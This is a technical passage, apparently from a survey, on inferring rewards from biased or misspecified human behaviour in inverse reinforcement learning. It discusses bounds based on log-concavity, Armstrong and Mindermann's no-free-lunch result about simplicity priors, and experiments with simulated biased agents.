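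Their example has one state, and an action is a number between 0 and 1. A demonstrator with $\theta$ near 0 prefers low actions, and one with $\theta$ near 1 prefers high ones. The spike multiplies the probability density around one high action by a billion, but only if $\theta$ is below 0.001. If the spike is $10^{-12}$ wide, the divergence is only about 0.012. An observer who sees only this action infers that $\theta$ is near 1 when it is near 0.

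But this demonstrator chooses an action inside the spike only about once in 1,700 times. A longer record of her behaviour would contain mostly ordinary actions and point to a low $\theta$. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that the bias is adversarial and that the data need not represent the demonstrator's usual behaviour. Skalse and Abate's theorem about small changes in the policy doesn't have this weakness, since it assumes unlimited data.

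### The linear bound

The favourable theorem requires strong log-concavity. A model has this property if, for some constant $c > 0$, every state and action, and any two parameter values,

$$\log f_{\theta'}(a \mid s) \le \log f_{\theta}(a \mid s) + \nabla_\theta \log f_{\theta}(a \mid s)^{\top}(\theta' - \theta) - \frac{c}{2}\,\lVert \theta' - \theta \rVert^2$$

(The paper prints $\theta - \theta'$ in the gradient term, which must be a slip.) With a single parameter, this means that the graph of each action's log-probability always bends downwards, with a curvature of at least $c$. Under this condition,

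$$\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert \hat\theta - \theta^* \rVert^2\right] \le \frac{2}{c}\;\mathbb{E}_{s}\left[D\bigl(g_{\theta^*}(\cdot \mid s)\,\|\,f_{\theta^*}(\cdot \mid s)\bigr)\right]$$

The average on the left is over data sets, and the average on the right is over the states the demonstrator visits. A model can therefore have a small error by this measure even if it is badly wrong in rarely visited states or about people with other preferences.

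With unlimited data, the observer minimises the average negative log-probability of the demonstrator's actions. Because of the curvature, this loss is higher at $\theta^*$ than at its minimiser $\hat\theta$ by at least $\frac{c}{2}\lVert \hat\theta - \theta^* \rVert^2$. The loss at any $\theta$ equals the entropy of the demonstrator's behaviour plus the divergence between that behaviour and $f_\theta$. Divergences are never negative, so the loss at $\theta^*$ exceeds the minimum by at most the divergence at $\theta^*$. Combining the two inequalities proves the theorem.

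This argument requires only the observer's own model to be strongly log-concave, so she can check the condition without knowing how people really behave. Hong and colleagues also require it of the demonstrator's policy, and the last step of their proof averages one term over the wrong policy. Their conclusion still holds with unlimited data. In that case, the bound also covers the demonstrator with spikes if the observer's model meets the condition, although they say the favourable theorem excludes her because her policy isn't log-concave. The unfavourable theorem is possible because the data are unrepresentative.

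For the commuter with the habit, the observer infers that the stairs are better by 0.49 instead of 0.8, an error of 0.31. If the observer knows that the gap lies between −2 and 2, then $c$ is about 0.105 and the theorem limits the error to 0.45. Since 0.49 is greater than 0.45, she can conclude that the stairs are better. Halving the habit roughly halves the error, because for small changes the divergence grows with the square of the change in probability.

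Collecting more data does not remove this error. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove fast convergence to the best-fitting reward, even when the behavioural model is wrong. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) notes that this reward remains well defined under a wrong model but is not necessarily the agent's own.

A similar curvature argument applies to people's comparisons of trajectories. In *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026), the learner's model of the environment is inexact, so its beliefs about the environment's hidden state are too. With suitable tuning, the resulting bias shrinks in proportion to the square root of the error in those beliefs.

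### What strong log-concavity requires

The observer first needs a limit on the size of the reward. Commuters who prefer the stairs by 9 or by 10 both take them almost every morning, so the log-probability of taking them is nearly flat at gaps this large. If the gap could lie anywhere between −10 and 10, $c$ would fall to about 0.000045. In the habit example, the theorem's error bound would then be 22, which is more than the range's full width of 20.

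Strong log-concavity also requires different parameter values to give different policies. If two values gave the same policy, every action would be more probable at their midpoint than at either value, which is impossible because probabilities add up to 1. It therefore excludes every class of rewards that contains two rewards differing only by potential shaping.

Hong and colleagues' intuition for the condition is that, as a parameter increases, an action that has become less attractive can't become more attractive again. They also give a simple navigation problem that breaks this rule. Suppose going up leads to a choice between two goals, worth $\theta$ and $10 - \theta$, and the alternative is worth 6. Going up is then worth the better goal's value, so it is the best action when $\theta$ is at most 4 or at least 6, but not in between. A Boltzmann-rational agent with $\beta = 1$ goes up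 98% of the time when $\theta$ is 0 or 10, but only 27% of the time when it is 5.

For the maximum causal entropy model, watching the whole route solves this problem. With $\alpha = 1$ and no discounting, the probability of going up and then choosing the first goal is

$$\frac{e^{\theta}}{e^{\theta} + e^{10-\theta} + e^{6}}$$

and its logarithm bends downwards everywhere. Going up fits a high or a low $\theta$ equally well, but the choice of goal distinguishes them. The Boltzmann-rational model keeps a kink at $\theta = 5$, where the better goal changes, so the same remedy doesn't work there.

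Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's results generalise this in the earlier setting, where rewards are weighted sums of known features. With unlimited data, the loss is convex whatever the demonstrator does, and it curves upwards in every direction exactly when behaviour identifies the weights. If the weights also have a known maximum size, this curvature has a positive minimum, so the short proof above gives a similar bound without requiring individual actions to have log-concave probabilities. With finite data and random transitions, however, the likelihood is generally not log-concave, and an algorithm that maximises it may stop at a poor solution.

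### Experiments in grids and a landing game

Hong and colleagues also bound the divergence caused by two particular biases. Suppose the demonstrator follows the maximum causal entropy model but uses a discount factor $\gamma_2$ where the observer assumes $\gamma_1$. With $|\mathcal{A}|$ actions and rewards between $-R_{\max}$ and $R_{\max}$, the average divergence is at most

$$\frac{2\,|\mathcal{A}|\,R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma_1)(1-\gamma_2)}\;\lvert \gamma_1 - \gamma_2 \rvert$$

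The bound for false beliefs about the transition dynamics is similar, but it has $(1-\gamma)^2$ in the denominator and replaces the difference in discount factors with the largest error in any action's next-state probabilities. Under both bounds, the divergence goes to zero as the bias does, but the bounds are loose. For example, with five actions, rewards up to 1 and discount factors of 0.9 and 0.89, the discount-factor bound is 9.1. The divergence would be only 4.6 for a demonstrator who always took an action to which the model assigns a probability of 1%.

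The experiments test whether the actual errors are better behaved.

| Task | Unknown parameter | Source of the behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Three 8-by-4 grids | Reward at the goal, between 1 and 4 | Simulated agents that underestimate random slips or discount too steeply |
| Lunar Lander, continuous actions | Position of the landing pad, between 0 and 1 | Simulated pilots that misjudge their engine power or haven't finished learning |
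| Lunar Lander, discrete actions | Position of the landing pad, between 0 and 1 | A policy trained to imitate 10 people |

In the grids, the true reward at the goal was 3, but the agent could settle for a closer waypoint worth 1. It moved in an unintended direction 30% of the time. An agent that underestimated this risk headed for the goal too readily, while an impatient one preferred the waypoint. The experimenters calculated exactly how often each agent visited each state, so there was no sampling error. The observer chose among 64 values for the reward.

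Lunar Lander is a computer game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a pad. Here the observer chose among 32 pad positions, using samples of 10,000 observations. The experimenters repeated the sampling 10 times and simulated unfinished learning by stopping a pilot's training early.

Hong and colleagues present the errors only as graphs. In both tasks, small divergences came with small reward errors, and the reward error grew less than proportionally with the divergence. The divergence predicted the reward error better than the size of the bias did. In one grid, both the reward error and the divergence rose especially fast as the agent's beliefs about slipping became less accurate.

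The experimenters pooled trajectories from 10 people and trained a policy to imitate them. People tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways, particularly when the pad was off-centre. The observer's model followed the human policy with probability $\alpha_h$ and a near-optimal policy otherwise. As $\alpha_h$ increased, both the divergence and the reward error fell. In a second experiment, they kept the observer's model near-optimal and gradually made the demonstrator more human-like, with similar results.

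Part of this outcome was certain in advance, because mixing the true policy into the model always reduces the divergence at least in proportion to the amount mixed in, and the model is exactly right when $\alpha_h = 1$. The informative finding is that the reward error also fell steadily as the model improved, with no sudden failure close to the correct model. The imitating policy also blends the behaviour of ten people, who may each have made different mistakes.

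In all these experiments, the only unknown part of the reward is a single number within a known range. No two candidate rewards differ by potential shaping, so the observer can't confuse such a pair. The experiments support the claim that ordinary biases are much less harmful than adversarial ones when the observer knows nearly everything about the reward. They don't test rewards with many unknown parameters, and Hong and colleagues report no values of $c$ for their models.

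### Three criticisms of the favourable theorem

Skalse and Abate object to how Hong and colleagues measure reward error and to their assumption that a single reward fits the data best. They also say that Hong and colleagues rely on an opaque and mostly unexamined condition.

The criticism of the distance affects only how the theorem should be interpreted. The commuter from the previous section prefers the lift by 0.01 and has a 1% habit of taking the stairs, so the observer infers that the stairs are better by 0.01. The divergence is 0.00005 and the parameter error is 0.02, so the theorem easily holds, even though the inferred reward ranks all policies in reverse.

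Hong and colleagues chose this distance because people often want to use a reward in an environment they don't yet know, where unfavourable dynamics could magnify small disagreements. When the reward is a weighted sum of features, this magnification has a limit. If no feature vector is longer than $B$, a program that maximises the learned reward loses at most

$$\frac{2B}{1-\gamma}\,\lVert \hat\theta - \theta^* \rVert$$

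of true reward, whatever the dynamics. A small parameter error therefore does bound the absolute loss, but with $\gamma = 0.98$ and $B = 1$, an error of 0.1 still allows a loss of 10. The loss relative to what is at stake, which the STARC distance measures, has no such bound.

The theorem assumes a unique best-fitting reward, which limits where it applies. Hong and colleagues call this assumption rather strong and treat ambiguity as a separate issue, but the two can't be fully separated because strong log-concavity already implies uniqueness. For an unrestricted reward function in an environment with several states, no positive $c$ exists, so the theorem gives no guarantee. One could measure error only in the directions that behaviour identifies, but then the theorem wouldn't bound the error in the other directions, which matter if the environment changes.

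The criticism of log-concavity is also about scope. It was fair to Hong and colleagues' paper, which offers an intuition and a counterexample but no general test for log-concavity. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's later result provides a test for one important model. Hong and colleagues warn that relying on the bound when its conditions fail could lead to catastrophically bad inferences that go unnoticed.

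### Demonstrators whose behaviour fits a nearby reward

Villin and colleagues measure the error by its effect on performance instead. They assume that a misspecified expert behaves exactly as the maximum causal entropy model predicts, but for slightly wrong feature weights $\tilde\theta$. This could describe someone who has slightly misunderstood the goal of a task. The same $\tilde\theta$ must explain the expert's behaviour in every available environment, and it must satisfy

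$$\frac{B\,T(T+1)}{\alpha}\,\lVert \tilde\theta - \theta^* \rVert \le 1$$

where $T$ is the number of steps and the distance counts only directions that some environment can reveal.

Since the model is correct for $\tilde\theta$, the learner recovers the identifiable part of $\tilde\theta$ at the usual rate. The expert's mistake adds an error of at most a constant times the expert's own loss, and more demonstrations don't remove this error.

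An expert whose randomness differs from what the learner assumes is a special case. If the learner assumes a weight $\alpha$ for the randomness bonus and the expert's weight is $\alpha'$, the expert behaves as if the reward were $\alpha/\alpha'$ times its true size. The expert's loss is then at most a constant times

$$\left(\frac{\alpha}{\alpha'} - 1\right)^2$$

The loss grows with the square of the mismatch because the best policy for the true reward is at a maximum, where small changes in either direction have almost no effect. For the commuter who prefers the stairs by 0.8, with $\alpha = 1$, inferring a reward 10% too large leads to a loss of about 0.0007, and inferring one 20% too large leads to a loss of about 0.0026, nearly four times as much. These losses include the randomness bonus, and if only the reward counted, a wrong scale would cause no loss.

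In the worst-case examples, small changes in behaviour correspond to large changes in the reward. The nearby-reward assumption excludes these examples by directly limiting how much the reward can change. It resembles Skalse and Abate's lemma that a harmless demonstrator behaves as the model predicts for an altered but equivalent reward. Villin and colleagues instead start by assuming that the altered reward's feature weights are close to the original's.

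Requiring the same $\tilde\theta$ in every environment also excludes many human biases. Suppose a person halves the value of a reward for each step of delay, while the learner assumes no discounting. To the learner, a reward of 8 looks like 4 when it is one step away and 2 when it is two steps away, so no single altered reward explains both choices.

The result can also require the two sets of weights to be extremely close. With the values used in Villin and colleagues' experiments ($T = 100$, $\alpha = 1/20$ and $B = 1$), the weights could differ by no more than about 0.000005. The experiments don't show whether larger differences would be safe, because they used only experts who followed the model exactly. The result also excludes deterministic experts.

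### Where the favourable and unfavourable theorems differ

Strong log-concavity implies that two parameter values at distance $x$ lead to policies with a divergence of at least $cx^2/2$ in every state. Skalse and Abate's condition for tolerating small changes in the policy has the same form, since it requires distant rewards to produce clearly different policies. Both analyses therefore use the same requirement for stable inference, but they reach opposite conclusions because they apply it to different sets of rewards and measure distance differently.

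The favourable theorems measure error in absolute terms. They assume a bounded class in which every change to the parameters changes behaviour by at least a fixed amount, or they ignore the changes that don't. The unfavourable theorems measure error relative to the stakes and allow rewards that differ by potential shaping or successor redistribution. For small changes in the policy, changing the measure alone is enough to reverse the conclusion, as in the example of the commuter with a preference of 0.01. For a wrong discount factor or wrong dynamics, the conclusion also depends on the class of rewards.

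In the earlier example with a discount factor of 0.89, action $a$ gave 8.9, $b$ gave 0 and $y$ gave 10, and the demonstrator chose evenly. The demonstrator would have chosen the same way if every reward had had the opposite sign. Suppose the observer already knows the rewards for $a$ and $b$, which rules out the opposite signs, and has to infer only the reward in $y$. If she wrongly assumes a factor of 0.9, she infers 9.89 instead of 10, an error of about 1%. When she then plans with a factor of 0.9, she will conclude that the two actions are equally good, although $b$ is better by 0.1 under the true rewards. She therefore can't tell which action is better, but she loses at most 0.1 by choosing wrongly.

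## Learning the model of behaviour together with the reward

So far the observer has chosen her behavioural model in advance and accepted the resulting errors. She could instead try to learn both the model and the reward from the same behaviour. If a person keeps choosing badly in a recognisable way, she might notice the pattern and correct for it. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) prove that behaviour alone can't support such a correction, and argue that preferring simple explanations doesn't help either. Later methods learn biases by adding further assumptions.

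### Five explanations of one cake

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person by a pair $(p, R)$. The reward $R$ gives each state and action a number between −1 and 1, and the planner $p$ is a model of behaviour that maps a reward to a policy. A pair fits the policy $\pi$ if $p(R) = \pi$. Armstrong and Mindermann assume the observer already knows what the person would do in every state, so she would learn nothing by watching him for longer.

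Suppose a man resolves at noon not to eat the cake in his fridge, and in the evening he eats it. A natural explanation is that he enjoys cake (0.6) but sleeps badly after it (−1, one step later), and that he is a naïve hyperbolic discounter with $k = 1$. From noon, eating is worth $0.6/2 - 1/3 = -0.03$, so he resolves to skip it. In the evening it is worth $0.6 - 1/2 = 0.1$, so he eats. Four other pairs fit equally well:

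| Planner | Reward | What a program maximising this reward would do in the evening |
|---|---|---|
| Naïve hyperbolic discounter | 0.6 for eating, −1 for the night after | Keep the cake from him |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for resolving, 1 for eating, 0 for anything else | Serve the cake |
| Resolves and then eats, whatever the reward | 0 for everything | Either, since nothing matters to him |
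| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for resolving, −1 for eating, 0 for anything else | Keep the cake from him |
| Reverses the sign of the reward, then plans like the naïve discounter | −0.6 for eating, 1 for the night after | Serve the cake |

Armstrong and Mindermann call the pairs in the second, third and fourth rows degenerate. In the second row, the man is fully rational and wants to do exactly what he does. In the third, he has no preferences, and his planner is his policy. In the fourth, he is perfectly anti-rational and always does what he least wants. An observer can construct these pairs for any policy.

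### The no-free-lunch theorem

The theorem is that for every policy $\pi$ and every reward $R$, some planner $p$ satisfies $p(R) = \pi$. One such planner ignores the reward and always returns $\pi$, which proves the theorem. An observer who allows every planner therefore can't rule out any reward.

Observing the demonstrator in more environments doesn't help if the planner can be any function, because it can then return whatever he does in the new environments too. A second environment was informative in the earlier results because the demonstrator turned his reward into behaviour by the same known rule in both.

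Armstrong and Mindermann combine this with a 2017 result by Everitt and colleagues to show how much a program could lose by acting on its guess. Whatever policy the program follows, there is a reward for which its regret is at least half the largest regret possible. For example, suppose the program must serve the cake or withhold it, and one option is worth 1 to the man and the other −1. It may lose 2 if it always serves the cake, but if it tosses a coin, it loses 1 on average whichever option he prefers.

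### Why a preference for simplicity may not help

When many explanations fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. A planner that ignores the reward seems like a contrived explanation that this rule should exclude. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity $K$, the length of the shortest computer program that produces an object.

Any pair that fits can be turned into the policy with one short instruction, which applies the planner to the reward. The policy can be turned into a degenerate pair with a few more, such as "give a reward of 1 for doing what the policy does". So for the pair with no preferences, written $(p_\pi, 0)$, and any other pair that fits,

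$$K(p_\pi, 0) \le K(p, R) + c$$

where $c$ is the length of the extra instructions. The same holds for the other two degenerate pairs, so all three are within $c$ of the simplest explanation possible. A similar argument covers the last row of the table. Reversing the signs of both planner and reward takes little code, so every pair has a counterpart of similar complexity with the opposite reward.

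These results depend on the programming language. A contrived language could represent the true pair by the symbol 0 and require a very long program for every other pair. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore consider only "reasonable" languages, in which the extra instructions are short, and they acknowledge that nobody has settled which languages are reasonable. In most uses of the simplicity rule, the language matters less as data accumulate, because the data eventually rule out the wrong explanations. Here all the candidates fit all possible data, so more data cannot reduce the language's influence. If each extra bit of length halves an explanation's prior probability, a pair that is 20 bits longer than its rival remains about a million times less probable.

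Changing the measure of simplicity doesn't obviously help. Armstrong and Mindermann sketch a proof that the pair with no preferences is still among the simplest when running time is counted as well as program length. The same holds for the other two degenerate pairs if the planner can read the code that computes the reward. Penalising the complexity of only the planner or only the reward fails because each degenerate pair has one trivial part. Requiring the two parts to be equally complex would exclude all three pairs, but it would not exclude a mixture of them, such as one that describes a man as having no preferences on weekdays and, at weekends, as wanting exactly what he does.

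### Whether the true pair could be the simplest

Choosing the simplest pair would still work if the true pair were clearly simpler than its rivals. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the true pair isn't close to the simplest, and they give three reasons but no proof.

The first is that a reasonable pair contains a great deal of information about biases, which the degenerate pairs lack. In one study they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods. A full account would have to give the size of this effect for each person and product, and explain why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine.

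They also argue that much of this information can't come from the policy, because people disagree about what counts as irrational. Judgements differ between cultures and individuals, and even one person's answers can change with the order of the questions. Finally, philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple rule that separates what people want from how they fall short of it, but they haven't found one.

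These reasons show that the true pair is complex, but the conjecture requires it to be more complex than the shortest description of the policy. If the man's brain combines something like a reward with something like a planner, the shortest program that reproduces his behaviour might do so too. In that case the degenerate pairs, which contain the policy, would also contain the true pair and be slightly longer than it. But the true pair determines which of his actions are mistakes as well as what he does, and specifying the mistakes takes extra length unless a short program can work them out from the policy. Nobody has found such a program, but one may exist.

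The pair with the opposite reward would remain a problem even if the conjecture were false. The simplicity rule wouldn't necessarily reject this pair for its two extra minus signs, because a program that lists what the man dislikes and minimises it needn't be longer than one that lists what he likes and maximises it. Which program is shorter can depend on the programming language.

A further objection is that the argument would also undermine physics. One could "explain" every event in the universe by a law that lists them all, yet physicists prefer simple laws and do well. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a follow-up post by one of the paper's authors, considers two physical theories that make identical predictions. No data can change their relative probability, but this doesn't matter in practice, because either theory can be used for prediction. It does matter with preferences,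 because the first and last rows of the table predict the same behaviour, but a program should withhold the cake according to one and serve it according to the other.

Asking the man what he wants does not by itself exclude the degenerate pairs. Speaking is an action, so the policy already includes what he says. If he says that he wishes he had left the cake alone, the man in the second row wants to say that. His words are evidence about his reward only if the observer assumes that he is sincere and knows what he wants.

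Looking inside an agent could provide evidence about its reward function that is missing from its behaviour. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice is playing poker against Bob and calls his bet. She may want his money, or she may want to flatter him by losing. One possible program for Alice estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above one half. Another estimates it from Bob's confident manner and calls if it is below one half. Both call in this hand, but the code shows in which case Alice is trying to win. This works only if the variables mean what their names suggest, and a brain has no labelled variables.

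### Learning biases in simulated grids

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, add assumptions that exclude the degenerate pairs and test whether joint learning then works. They assume that the demonstrator plans the same way in similar environments. This isn't enough by itself, since someone who maximises a reward everywhere behaves like someone who minimises its negative everywhere. They therefore also assume either that the observer knows the demonstrator's reward in some of the tasks or that the demonstrator is close to optimal.

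Their planner is a value iteration network, a neural network whose structure imitates the usual calculation of an optimal policy. It takes a map and a reward and returns a policy. The observer can fit the behaviour by adjusting the network alone, the rewards alone, or both at once.

If the observer knows the rewards behind 7,000 of the policies, she trains the network on those and then infers the rewards behind another 1,000. If she knows none of the rewards, she first trains the network to imitate simulated optimal agents, uses it to make a first guess at the rewards, and then adjusts the network and the rewards together on 8,000 policies. This second method uses near-optimality only as a starting point, and nothing in the data keeps the network's planning close to optimal during the final step.

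The tests used random 14-by-14 grids with seven rewarded or penalised squares. The six kinds of demonstrator were optimal agents, naïve and sophisticated hyperbolic discounters, myopic agents that saw only nearby rewards, and agents that under- or overestimated the risk of slipping. Each kind also had a version with Boltzmann noise. The table gives the true reward, as a percentage of the maximum, that a program earned by planning optimally with the inferred reward.

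| How the observer models the demonstrator | Six without noise | Six with noise | All twelve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network trained on optimal agents | 86.6 | 47.4 | 67.0 |
| Network trained on Boltzmann-rational agents | 74.6 | 84.8 | 79.7 |
| Network trained on tasks with known rewards | 86.6 | 92.5 | 89.5 |
| Network and rewards learned together, starting from optimal | 87.0 | 85.8 | 86.4 |
| Network and rewards learned together, no such start | 2.6 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
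| Exact planner for an optimal agent, no network | 95.8 | 48.1 | 71.9 |

Both learning methods did better on average than assuming a fixed model with the same network. But the network only approximates planning, and Shah and colleagues conclude that this hurts performance more than learning the biases helps. Their figures support this for demonstrators without noise, where an exact planner with a slightly wrong model earned about 96% and the learned planners about 87%. With noisy demonstrators, the same exact planner earned 48%, far less than either learning method.

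Without the optimal starting point, joint learning recovered almost nothing, as the theorem suggests it would, but it predicted behaviour better than the other methods. In new grids with the same rewards but different walls, it predicted 72% of the optimal demonstrator's actions, compared with 64% for joint learning from the optimal start. Many squares have several equally good actions, which makes high accuracy hard to reach. The exact planner predicted only 26% of the actions but, when learning from that demonstrator, earned 98% of the possible reward. An observer who picked the method with the most accurate predictions would therefore have ended up with the least useful reward.

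Shah and colleagues used thousands of complete policies from simulated demonstrators in simple grids. They also call the assumption of one planner for all tasks very strong, because people may use different rules of thumb in different tasks. For example, someone who overeats in the evening may plan his finances well.

### Recent methods and what they assume

Known rewards also make it possible to infer new rewards without modelling the planner. In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) train a network on examples of behaviour paired with the true reward, so that it maps new behaviour directly to a reward. They don't need to assume that people are rational, but the new behaviour must come from the same distribution as the training examples. They prove that, with enough data and a flexible enough network, the inferred reward approaches the average of the possible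 rewards, weighted by their probability given the behaviour. A program that maximises this average does as well as possible given the information in the behaviour.

Such a program can still make most of its users worse off. Suppose that 70% of people who resolve to skip a cake and then eat it lose 0.4 by eating, while the other 30% gain 1. The average gain from eating is $0.7 \times (-0.4) + 0.3 \times 1 = 0.02$, so the program gives everyone cake.

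On Shah and colleagues' grids, the method came close to the maximum for every kind of demonstrator. In a simulated robotics task, the demonstrations showed an arm reaching towards a goal without picking up the object it was supposed to move there. A robot trained on the inferred reward covered 82% of the distance to the goal on average, compared with 90% for one trained on the true reward. The standard imitation methods made no progress. Training used 1,280 tasks, each with 100 demonstrations and 10,000 states labelled with their rewards. In a harder test, where the arm circled the wrong place, the robot covered only 2% of the distance when training used 80 tasks with 100 labelled states each. The method also sometimes inferred rewards that a robot could exploit in states the labels didn't cover.

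The labels came from a simulator. An experimenter could assign people a goal and treat it as their true reward, but she would have to assume that they adopted it and that they would show the same biases when pursuing their own goals.

*Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues, 2025) assumes that the observer knows the reward and wants to learn the bias. Its simulated driver plans as if only some of the objects on the road existed. The driver tends to choose a set that leads to good driving without being too large, but it may also habitually notice or ignore certain kinds of object, such as ice. The observer knows the possible habits in advance and estimates their strengths.

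With 1,000 simulated drivers in a small grid, the method recovered the habits for ice and traffic cones well, but it was less accurate for parked cars. Hitting a parked car carries such a large penalty that drivers attend to parked cars almost regardless of their habit. Biases and rewards are both hard to measure when they rarely affect behaviour.

Banerjee and colleagues also applied an ordinary IRL method to the behaviour of a driver who ignored ice. The method could adjust the discount factor, the amount of noise and a bonus for driving on ice, but it couldn't reproduce the behaviour. The driver crossed two icy patches about equally often, while the fitted policy mostly avoided the second. So an observer can tell from behaviour that a model is wrong when only a few rewards are allowed. But an observer who gave every square and action its own reward could have matched how often the driver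 took each action in each square. Banerjee and colleagues leave learning the reward and the bias together to future work.

Rawat and Rust describe a method by Hoiles and colleagues that estimates the reward and the model of behaviour together. It assumes that people gather information until the cost of gathering more would exceed the benefit, and it tests whether any combination of reward and information cost explains their choices. If one does, the method recovers both. The method assumes optimal attention instead of optimal choice, so a person who allocates attention badly would still mislead the observer.

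Another approach keeps the Boltzmann form but lets $\beta$ vary. For language models trained on people's comparisons of answers, *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) treats rationality as depending on the answers compared instead of fitting one $\beta$ to all the data. Choices alone can't separate $\beta$ from the size of the reward, so an observer who lets $\beta$ vary freely needs other information to tell a careless judgement from a weak preference.

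### Which assumptions behaviour can test

Behaviour can test an assumption only if the assumption rules some behaviour out. The assumption that the demonstrator is close to optimal rules out nothing by itself, because every policy is optimal for a reward that gives 1 for following it. It becomes testable once the observer limits the possible rewards. If the man's reward depends only on eating and sleeping, he discounts exponentially, and he announces his plans honestly, then he can't resolve to skip the cake and later eat it. If he does, the observer knows that at least one of these assumptions is false, but not which one. He may be impatient, or he may enjoy making resolutions.

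The observer can check the predictions of a specific planner. A naïve discounter expects to keep his resolution, so at noon he won't pay for a lock on the fridge, whereas a sophisticated one would pay a small amount. If the man buys the lock, the naïve explanation is wrong. If he doesn't, that supports the naïve explanation, but it also supports the version with both signs reversed, which makes the same prediction.

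The observer can partly test the assumption of a constant planner in the same way. If she knows the rewards for some tasks, she can set a few of those tasks aside, learn the planner from the rest, and check whether she can use it to recover the rewards of the tasks she set aside. She can't do this for the tasks whose rewards she wants to learn, so she has to assume that the man's biases are the same in those tasks.

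Observing behaviour can't show whether a stable tendency is a bias or a preference. Deciding which it is requires assumptions that Armstrong and Mindermann call normative. Because people often agree about what others want and when others are being irrational, Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share such assumptions, which can't be learned from observation alone. Most people would take the man's resolution as his real preference and the eating as a lapse, but his behaviour is equally consistent with the opposite view.

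## Experiments with artificial agents whose reward is known

In experiments with artificial agents, the experimenter chooses the true reward, so she can check the inferred reward against it. She also gives the agent a known bias, records its behaviour, and infers the reward twice, first with a model that includes the bias and then with one that leaves it out. The error under the correct model shows how much the bias itself obscures the reward. Any further error under the wrong model comes from misspecification.

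Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, give two reasons for using simulated agents instead of people. Experimenters can't choose which biases a person has. They also can't find out her true reward by asking, because the same biases may distort her answer.

### Eight biased planners

An optimal agent can plan by value iteration, which repeats one calculation for every state until the values stop changing:

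$$V(s) \leftarrow \max_a \sum_{s'} \tau(s' \mid s,a)\,\bigl(R(s,a,s') + \gamma V(s')\bigr)$$

Chan and colleagues create each bias by changing one part of this formula.

| Part changed | Bias | Effect on the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | Boltzmann noise | Usually, but not always, picks the better action |
| Transition dynamics | Illusion of control | Misjudges how predictable the results of its actions are |
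| Transition dynamics | Optimism or pessimism | Overrates the chance of good or bad results |
| Reward | Prospect bias | Responds less than proportionally to large gains and losses, and weighs losses differently from gains |
| Sum of rewards | Extremal bias | Cares about the best moment instead of the total |
| Discounting | Low discount factor | Gives later rewards too little weight |
| Discounting | Limited horizon | Counts rewards fully for a few steps and ignores the rest |
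| Discounting | Hyperbolic discounting | Discounts steeply at first and less steeply later |

The first tests used 20 randomly generated decision problems with ten states and two actions. The reward had three unknown numbers with four possible values each, which gives 64 candidates. The observer saw 3, 15 or 30 steps of behaviour and calculated the exact probability of every candidate. Chan and colleagues scored the result by log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the observer gives to the true reward, so lower is better. An observer who considers all candidates equally likely has a log loss of 4.16.

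### When irrational behaviour reveals more

With 30 steps and a correct model, every bias except prospect bias had at least one strength at which the agent revealed more about its reward than an optimal agent did. Optimism helped most, followed by a distorted sense of control and Boltzmann noise with $\beta = 10$. The most helpful distortion of control made the agent believe that the results of its actions were more random than they were, which is the reverse of the usual illusion of control. Many other strengths made inference harder. Chan and colleagues compared the best strength of each bias with the optimal agent, so their result shows that a bias can help, but not that biases usually help.

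Behaviour is informative about rewards only if different rewards lead to different behaviour. In a 5-by-5 grid with a hole, one square had a reward of 4 and another had a reward of either 0 or 1. The optimal agent always detoured around the hole to the 4, so an observer could learn nothing about the smaller reward from its route. An agent with a horizon of five steps went to the second square whenever its reward was 1. This agent earned less than the optimal one, but an observer who knew its horizon could tell whether the smaller reward was 0 or 1.

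Chan and colleagues found the same effect in a driving simulation. The driver had to merge into a lane with two slower cars while trying to keep up speed, and the observer had to infer which of four weights the driver put on speed. A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged between the two cars whatever the weight. A driver who planned fewer steps ahead left the road to overtake if the weight on speed was high enough.

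| | 3 steps planned ahead | 5 steps | 7 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log loss | 0.690 | 0.824 | 1.383 |
| Information gained | 0.696 | 0.562 | 0.004 |
| Similarity of inferred and true reward | 0.999 | 0.940 | 0.350 |
| Return from using the inferred reward | 0.939 | 0.981 | 0.856 |

The information gained is very close to what an observer would get from noticing only whether the driver left the road. That observation gives $\log 2 = 0.693$ nats if two of the four weights lead to overtaking, and 0.562 nats if only one does. The short-sighted drivers therefore revealed little more than whether their weight on speed was above some level.

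The last two rows come from a second method, which returns a single best reward. Similarity is the cosine of the angle between the inferred and true weights, and a return of 1 is the best possible. Chan and colleagues started this method's search at the true weights, so the high similarities are less impressive. At seven steps the search ended far from the true weights, yet a car using the resulting reward still achieved 86% of the best return. As in earlier examples, a badly wrong reward can still produce good behaviour in the environment where the observer learned it.

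Chan and colleagues also prove that irrational behaviour can be arbitrarily more informative than optimal behaviour. One of their proofs uses the fact, described earlier, that an observer can infer the size of a reward from a Boltzmann-rational agent's rate of mistakes. The proof assumes that the observer knows this rate exactly, even when rewards are large and mistakes are very rare.

### The cost of assuming Boltzmann rationality

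Chan and colleagues then had the observer treat every agent as Boltzmann-rational with $\beta = 10$. Their graphs show that this mistake harmed the observer's inferences much more than the biases themselves did. She could even do worse than if she had kept her initial beliefs.

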